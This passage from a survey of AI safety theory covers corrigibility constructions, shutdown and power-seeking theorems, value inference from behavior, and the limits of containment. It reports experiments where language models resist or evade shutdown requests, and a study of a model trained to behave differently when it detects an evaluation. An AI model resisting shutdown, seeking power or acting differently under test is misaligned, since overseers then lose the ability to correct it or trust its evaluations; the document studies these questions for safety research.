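Nayebi answers the no-go theorem with a construction with five utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a one-round version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied, the agent maximizes the weighted sum of these utilities. Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. Waiting earns 8 and acting without approval loses 8, a difference of 16. Under the bounds in Nayebi's proof, the agent can gain at most 2 × 4 + 3 + 2 × 1 = 13 from the other utilities by not waiting, so it waits. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, the best policy satisfies every requirement that applies to a single round.

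The sum is a single number, so the construction does not show that scalar rewards are the problem. The construction escapes the no-go theorem because the sum directly rewards deference and no action can overwrite it. In Thornley's terms, the agent is no longer indifferent to attempted manipulation. Developers would still have to teach the agent what counts as deference or irreversible harm, and Thornley expects trouble there. An agent that waits for approval before every action also takes up a lot of human time.

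Ranked objectives have another problem under uncertainty. If the ranking is strict, the agent considers the second objective only when two options tie exactly on the first. Almost every action slightly changes the predicted chance that, for example, the switch will keep working, so exact ties are rare and the task almost never affects the choice. Nayebi's scheme partly avoids this because its safety utilities depend only on the current round, and waiting earns the full score for deference whatever the agent predicts. But the utilities for the switch and for irreversible effects depend on changes in the agent's beliefs, and even tiny changes can break a tie.

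With finite weights, the task affects the agent's choices again, but the agent can also accept a small enough safety loss for a large enough gain. To prevent this, the fourth weight must exceed the fifth by a factor that depends on the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect. In the example, a smallest penalty of 0.001 requires a fourth weight above 2,000. As the smallest penalty approaches zero, the required weights grow without limit and the ranking becomes strict.

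Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to imperfectly learned utilities. New agents must inherit the five utilities, since no program can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent is safe. The extended theorem is very restrictive because it requires a discount factor γ below 1/9, which means that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. This bound follows from the requirement that one safety margin, which is at most the fourth weight α₄, exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ). B is at least the sum of the first four weights, and each of those weights is at least α₄, so B is at least 4α₄. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that also increases B.

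The bound on the probability of failure over T rounds also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1). With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so learning and planning errors would have to be hundreds of millions of times smaller than the safety margins. The bound therefore fails the third test for a feasibility proof, that the tolerated error should not shrink as the task grows. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, it can at best limit the probability of nearly complete loss to about 95%, even if the agent makes none of the errors covered by the first bound.

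### From the theorems to catastrophic risk

A common answer to worries about dangerous AI is that people could switch it off. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not refute this answer without further premises, because they describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog that wants to eat food it found in the street may still drop it when told to. A request gives an agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply anyway. The theorems support the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk only if agents will care so little about people that they continue after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues for the much weaker claim that full alignment is hard.

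Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish this. But the reply assumes that the agent cares at least somewhat about what people want. An agent that wants only paperclips learns from a shutdown request that the button is likely to be pressed, but the request gives it no reason to want paperclips less. The disagreement is about what values training will produce, which the shutdown theorems do not address because they take an agent's preferences as given.

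In an experiment reported by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply, which suggests that much of the resistance came from ambiguous instructions.

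Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of coding and computer tasks and let models check each request's signature. Across seven models, non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one set. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still continued, citing unfinished work. Without signatures, non-compliance was usually higher, but some of the most obedient models also stopped for fake requests hidden in their data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 26 of 32 cases.

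Resisting shutdown to finish a task fits the motive in Thornley's theorems, but resisting because the request might not be authentic does not. Neither experiment measured whether the models have complete, transitive and patient preferences, as the theorems assume, so the level of resistance neither confirms nor refutes the theorems. A model that complies may violate one of the assumptions.

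## Whether values can be identified from behavior

The agent in the off-switch game defers to a person because it expects the person's choices to reveal what the person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, which studies this kind of inference, an observer watches an agent act in a known Markov decision process and tries to infer the reward function behind its policy. Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The basic question is whether the reward is identifiable from behavior.

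Many different rewards fit an agent's behavior even if the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. This result is easy to confuse with a second one, which is that every reward fits, including the exact opposite of the true one, if the observer does not know how the agent does this.

### When the decision rule is known

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards fit a given policy, assuming that the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when

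(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a, respectively. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run reward from each state under the policy, so the condition means that no change of action leads to states with higher long-run reward on average. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good.

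A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a large family of rewards that lead to the same behavior. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. For example, a walker starts in a valley and stops on reaching a summit. The walker can take a cable car to the summit or a trail to a ridge, and from the ridge can climb to the summit or turn back. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for the valley, 10 for the ridge and 0 for the summit.

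| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Valley to summit by cable car | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Valley to ridge by trail | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Ridge to summit | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Ridge to valley | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 10 = −8.2 |

Under R, the trail and the climb together are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the cable car is worth 5. Under R′, the values are 7 and 3. At the ridge, climbing is worth 10 and turning back 8.1 under R, and 0 and −1.9 under R′. R′ lowers the value of every option in a state by that state's potential, so the best choice stays the same. This holds for any path, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. But R implies that the walker enjoys the climb, while R′ implies that the walker only wants to reach the ridge.

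An agent that always takes the best action reveals little about how much better it is. Researchers therefore often assume noisier choices, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/λ). Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, and a larger λ means more randomness. An agent chooses this way if it also gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. For this model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that could lie behind a policy. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward,

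f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

produces the policy π and makes v(s) the long-run value of each state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free. The walker has four possible moves and two independent choice probabilities, which leaves the potentials of the valley and the ridge undetermined.

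Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states that two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping, and traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend results of this kind to continuous states and actions. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also prove that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. However, they measure error by how strongly it affects the fit to behavior, so the rate does not cover differences that behavior cannot reveal.

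### Ways to remove the ambiguity

R and R′ would be distinguishable if the walker were more impatient. If γ is 0.4, the trail and the climb are worth only 4 under R, so the walker takes the cable car. Under the values of R′ in the table, the trail is still worth more, 7 against 3. A change in the environment can also distinguish them if the reward is attached to an action rather than to the place it leads to. If a landslide made the trail loop back to the valley, the walker would take the cable car under R, but under R′ would keep walking the loop forever, collecting 7 each time.

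Cao and colleagues proved a general version for the noisy model. If two agents have the same reward but different discount rates, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Amin and Singh let an experimenter design the environments. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. The experimenter learns the reward up to the choice of units and zero point, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The result excludes agents that are indifferent to everything, since they could behave like any other agent.

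Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang proves that this "anchor" determines all the other rewards, and calls the assumption a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. But an observer who assumes the wrong values for the anchor will also find a reward that fits the behavior perfectly, and so cannot detect the mistake from the data.

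These methods suit robots and laboratory animals better than people. An experimenter can put a mouse in one maze after another, but it is hard to find two people who differ only in patience, and what a person wants may change between observations.

Often the observer doesn't need the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. R′ is as good as R for planning the walker's route, but not for planning the route of someone less patient. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travelers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. An application like this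 needs to rank routes correctly on familiar kinds of roads, and many rewards would give the same ranking.

### When the decision rule is unknown

People forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases, so an observer has to infer how they decide as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π completely knows only that p(R) = π, which is one equation with two unknowns. Any reward fits, because one possible planner produces π for every reward.

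The walker's behavior fits all of these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best plan | R | Keep the trail open |
| Picks the worst plan | −R | Keep the walker away from the summit |
| Picks the same plan whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters to the walker |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | Never disturb the walker's habits |

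Watching the walker in more environments doesn't help, because someone who picks the best plan for R and someone who picks the worst plan for −R behave identically everywhere. Asking the walker doesn't help either, because the answer is more behavior to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do as a result. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

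Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not remove this result, although it usually removes results like it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. The shortest program that outputs a pair fitting the behavior can be extended with a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward, which gives π, and then output the pair "do π whatever the reward" and "0 everywhere". This senseless pair is therefore more complex than the simplest one by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. The same argument covers the last row of the table. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

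The proof holds for programming languages in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0", but they would need to know the true pair already. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of 20 bits between programs of "nearly the same length" changes the odds by a factor of about a million. But such small differences depend on the choice of language, which is not evidence about the person.

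Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the senseless ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Much of this detail may not follow from the policy, since people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot reliably separate R from −R.

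### When the assumed rule is wrong

Inferring values from behavior requires an assumption about how people decide. Most algorithms assume that people choose optimally or with one of two simple kinds of noise. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens if the assumption is false. Suppose the algorithm assumes rule f but the person follows rule g. With unlimited data, the algorithm settles on a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R), where R is the true reward. More data only increases its confidence in R_H.

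Whether the mistake matters depends on how R_H differs from R. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, and by shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged. A wrong assumption about how a person chooses therefore still gives the correct ranking if the person's behavior matches what the assumed rule would produce for a reward that differs from the true one only in these ways. For example, if a person's choices are half as noisy as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which rank policies in the same order.

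A mistake about patience can cause harm. The walker with γ = 0.4 takes the cable car. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9, and knows that the cable car is worth 5 and the trail 0, concludes that the climb is worth at most 5/0.9, or about 5.6, when it is actually worth 10. If the walker's impatience is a lapse they later regret, a helper that relied on this estimate would make the lapse worse.

This definition of robustness is all-or-nothing. A learned reward that ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order counts as a failure, just as −R does. The results therefore identify which mistakes can change the ranking, but an observer also needs to know how serious each mistake is.

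### The objection from everyday life

People usually work out what others want well enough to cook for a friend or to see that a chess player has blundered and did not mean to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with their theorem that behavior alone cannot reveal values, which applies to human observers too. If people agree about each other's motives, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, perhaps that others are roughly competent and want much the same things as they do.

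The reply is sound, but it also makes the theorem less discouraging. If people have such assumptions, developers can try to build those assumptions into a machine or train it to predict how people judge one another's motives.

Everyday success does not show that the assumptions are true, because people who agree could share a mistake. People also disagree about what is rational. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Friends can usually correct a misunderstanding, but people have less opportunity to correct a machine that acts on a mistaken inference at scale or faster than they can follow. Combining the values of many people raises further problems.

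### Inferring an AI system's goals

Assumptions drawn from human life are a weaker guide to AI systems, which may differ from people in what they pursue and how they fail. But developers can copy an AI system, place it in environments they have designed and record everything it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well such records predict what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximizes a score the observer can see, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. Beyond that, the observer does not know what the agent believes about cause and effect.

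In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. At a certain blood pressure, which 40% of patients have, all patients do well on B and half do well on A. The AI then treats a group of patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them. The 40% contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its estimate of B's advantage, and the other 60% contribute between −0.6 and 0.6. The total lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose. If 90% of the original patients had been at that level, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the observer could predict that the AI would choose B.

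Records from several environments narrow the range further. But if the AI knows only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues a hidden goal with no known relation to the visible score. If the hidden goal is instead met in at least 90% of the cases in which the visible score is good, the range for B's advantage is −0.64 to 0.82, which is wider than before but still informative. Some beliefs cannot be inferred however long the observer watches. For instance, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never determine from behavior whether an AI believes its decisions would have been equally good for a person of another race or gender.

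These bounds do not allow for an agent that behaves differently because someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) assumes that testers see behavior in only a finite set of situations, that systems can react to signs of a test, and that two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can tell the two systems apart. The proof multiplies the probabilities of each step in a test, which gives the same product for both systems. In one illustration, the test consists of 1,000 grids that contain lava, all with blue guardrails. An agent that always avoids lava and one that avoids it only where guardrails are common produce the same record.

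The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would hold even for systems that could not recognize a test, because no finite test covers every case. Recognition does, however, undermine random sampling. The election auditor needed only 83 ballots because the sample was representative. Test cases drawn at random from real use would give a similar guarantee about how often a system misbehaves, but only if the system cannot tell that they are tests.

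Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much a system's behavior can differ between testing and use. The difference in the probability of any kind of action is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's input reveals about whether it is in a test. I is zero if the input reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it reveals everything. For the bound to keep the difference within one percentage point, I would have to be at most 0.00005, and even a difference that small could include a rare disaster. Developers would also have trouble confirming that I is so low. If a classifier can tell tests from real use, I must be above some value, but if every classifier they try fails, a more capable system might still succeed.

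Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to show that ordinary training can produce such a system. The model complied when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Evidence from inside a model could distinguish cases that look the same from behavior alone. But Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects alignment and not just a response to the test.

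## Theorems about power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. If the claim is true, people can expect a capable AI agent to pursue those means even if tests cannot determine its goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. The worry is that an agent could take power from people without wishing to harm them.

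### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of this tendency. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, and V*(s, γ) is the most long-run reward an agent can get under R if it starts in state s. The power of s is

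POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In the smallest interesting case, an agent at a fork can move left to a single end state, A, or right to a junction where it chooses between two end states, B and C. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and cares only about its average reward over time, so rewards along the way don't matter. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Moving right is best when that state is B or C, which happens with probability 2/3.

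If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, A has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Another distribution would change these two values, but moving right would still be best with probability 2/3.

The theorems do not rely on a particular distribution. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and the six resulting reward functions form an orbit. A gets the 10 in two of them, so moving right is best in the other four. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor an option, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members favor it as favor the alternative. This count weights all members equally, although they point out that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

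The proof uses a symmetry. If a reward function makes moving left better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes moving right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favor right as favor left. The same argument works in larger environments if relabeling some states turns everything the agent could do after one move into part of what it could do after the other. Models often represent shutdown as a single end state, and agents that maximize average reward then tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

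A move that gains more power is not always the best move for most rewards. In another example, moving north leads to a state from which an agent can reach three end states, while moving northeast leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniformly distributed rewards, the northern state has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but moving north is best only a third of the time because it is a longer route to the two end states that both moves allow.

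These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) went further and concluded that an agent would very probably resist correction because most agents' goals conflict with people's.

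### Decision rules that are not optimal

Because real agents are rarely optimal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. The rule is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the parameter's values can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If n rearrangements do this for every parameter that leads to A, and the results are all different, then in every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given parameter) at least n times as many parameters lead to B as to A. A simple learning algorithm that tries several actions and keeps the best one can meet this condition, but a rule that always picks A cannot.

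Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward cannot direct it elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better are probably easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods in general become more retargetable as they improve, which would make power-seeking more likely in more capable systems.

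However, the theorem supports opposite predictions about survival for agents that choose by immediate reward and agents that choose by final outcome. Suppose an agent in the game has five possible first moves and will die unless it moves down. If it takes the move with the highest immediate reward, it picks one of the other four moves under about four fifths of the possible assignments, and dies. If it chooses by final outcome, it usually moves down, because surviving lets it reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by final outcome more dangerous and also more useful.

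### Goals compatible with training

An agent may also learn a goal that differs from the reward function its developers used. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far end of every training level, so the agent's actions are compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

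Suppose the agent then enters a new state in which it can shut down or move on to other states that it never saw in training. The rewards of unseen states did not affect its behavior in training, so rearranging them produces another compatible goal. If a goal makes shutdown best, shutdown must have a high reward, but the agent collects it only once. If the agent can return to some unseen state repeatedly, swapping that state's reward with shutdown's makes it better to keep running. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

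The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the other state is more than one. If the agent can reach that state on its second step and stay there, this number is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be above 1/2. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, that no training state is reachable from the new one, and that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with its training behavior. The assumption about negative rewards matters a great deal, because an agent that expected only losses from running would have a reason to stop. But the theorem addresses the right set of goals, those that could have produced the observed training behavior.

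### Why power gives only a partial ranking

The theorems so far concern rewards that add up over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model, a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent can assign any utilities to these outcomes, and it maximizes expected utility. Its power in a position depends on which lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes) it can bring about from there.

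Tarsney gives the agent random utilities to represent ignorance about its goals. Their distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utilities some probability, and give complete indifference probability zero. The agent then chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions above.

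Tarsney proves how strong the convergence is for four ways of ranking positions.

| A position ranks higher if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It also allows a small shift in any direction from each of the other's lotteries | Absolute |
| It offers all the other's lotteries after a relabeling of outcomes, and more | Weak |
| It allows a small shift in any direction from each of those relabeled lotteries | Strict |

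The first ranking roughly covers survival. A surviving agent can do nothing and get about the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so survival only adds options. Free information also adds options, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power fits the second ranking better, to the extent that it helps with every goal. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, in which case neither ranking applies.

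Tarsney proves that no complete ranking works, even with weak convergence. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, prefers X because its expected utility is 1 there and 5/6 in Y. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers Y because its expected utility is 1/2 there and 1/3 in X.

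Some distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, and others almost entirely of agents that are hard to please. Most agents choose X under the first kind and Y under the second, so neither position can rank higher. Choosing a single distribution would give an answer, but not necessarily a useful one. For example, if the four utilities are independent and uniform, each position is better exactly half the time. An agent prefers X when its two middling outcomes have a higher total utility than its best and worst, and the uniform distribution is symmetric between the two cases.

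Predictions become more precise if an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the hard-to-please agent would get 1 instead of 1/2, and the easily pleased one would still get 1. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position under every utility function, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

Whether an agent would take a risk to gain power depends on what it already has. Suppose a successful attempt is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An agent whose current position is worth 0.3 will try if its chance of success is above 30%, but an agent whose position is worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict much less in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can come close to absolute power and trying means giving up a lot.

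One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect an existential catastrophe by default if people create a machine superintelligence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that such arguments often run together:

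1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The plausibility of the first claim depends on what "power" means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the claim is trivially true if power means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost. It is less obvious if power means having more options, because more options take longer to consider and may cause resentment. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

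The second claim does not follow from the first, because pursuing something useful also has drawbacks and may fail. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but will not try to earn it, since the money would not be worth the effort. Bostrom's defenders might reply that acquiring resources would have very few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

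Gallow also tests the second claim directly by giving an agent random desires and asking which choices become more likely than chance. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such tendency toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney's result on survival is compatible with Gallow's because it concerns what an agent prefers when it gives up nothing by surviving.

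The third claim requires an agent that cares very little about anything it would destroy. Thorstad values money but would not rob a bank for it, even with no chance of being caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to wipe out every rival. The theorems do little to support the third claim because, as Thorstad notes, more power in the sense of Turner and colleagues puts an agent in a better position to reach its goals, which could include saving whales or helping people.

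Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count states. If developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland. In the fork example, replacing A with ten harmless end states would make moving left best for ten draws out of twelve. If real agents would respond this way, the danger has an easy fix, but if they would treat all the harmless states alike, the number of states is not a good guide to their behavior.

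The objection applies to any theorem that rearranges rewards among states, including Krakovna and Kramar's. It does not apply to Tarsney's argument about survival, because that argument compares what an agent can do before and after destruction without rearranging rewards. But Tarsney's argument shows only that survival is worth something to many agents, and they might give it up for a small benefit.

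### Whether the count applies to trained systems

The fact that most rearrangements of an agent's goals favor seeking power matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearranged goals. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, but this does not show that the person came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favor a crime, but it does not make any crime more likely.

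Training can produce results that are extremely unlikely under random selection. Almost no random string of twenty words is a grammatical sentence, yet language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences. A uniform count over all reward functions therefore provides very little information about a trained system. Turner now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, although he still considers the later theorems informative about agents that choose based on outcomes. Part of the problem, as a note in his paper with Tadepalli explains, is that reward changes a network during training, but the network need not end up pursuing reward.

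Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best reply to this objection, because it counts goals only where training provided no direct evidence. Language models are trained on billions of grammatical sentences, but an agent may never have faced a real opportunity to take power. Even so, what an agent learns in familiar situations affects what it does in new ones. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Choosing rewards for the unseen states at random would not predict such a systematic mistake.

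The theorem can still indicate how strongly training must favor goals that accept shutdown. Suppose 99 compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown for each one that favors accepting it, and training makes each accepting goal w times as likely as each avoiding one. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then w/(w + 99). It reaches 50% when w is 99, and 99% when w is 9,801. The theorem puts no limit on w, so the dispute is about how training shapes goals.

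Some defenders argue that training could reinforce misaligned goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with such goals would behave well while it expected people to penalize bad behavior. This would earn it high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. The mechanism is coherent, but it applies only to a system that already has misaligned goals and can tell when people will penalize bad behavior.

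Thorstad expects broad training to make severe errors less likely. He reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumors to speed up its research. This is weak evidence because a system hiding its goals would give the same answer. But the known cases of goals that generalize badly are also a weak basis for predicting catastrophe. In one he cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests, which is a mild failure by a simple system.

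These theorems describe a tendency to seek power under stated assumptions, and they do not prove that safe agents are impossible. In the fork example, a third of the draws favor A, and a developer who could set the agent's goal directly would only need to give A the highest reward. Tarsney's model does not cover Thornley's proposed agents, which have no preference between longer and shorter runs, because no utility function represents their preferences. The theorems leave open whether developers can reliably train an agent that lacks the tendency.

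## Undecidability, intractability and the cost of agreement

If training may produce an agent with dangerous goals, developers could try to check each finished system before running it. An ideal checker would take any program as input and report whether that program would ever do harm. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, shows that no checker can do this for every program.

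### Why no procedure can check every program

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, G runs forever, and if H outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

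*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to harm. For any program T and input I, the paper constructs a new program that first runs T on I, with no effect on the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a checker that could decide for every program whether it does harm would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem (1953) covers every property that depends only on what a program does. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

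From this, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people cannot contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any person. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine whenever its program would harm people and let it run otherwise. Never switching the machine on prevents all harm but fails the second condition. The theorem therefore does not rule out a strategy that stops every harmful program but also blocks some harmless ones.

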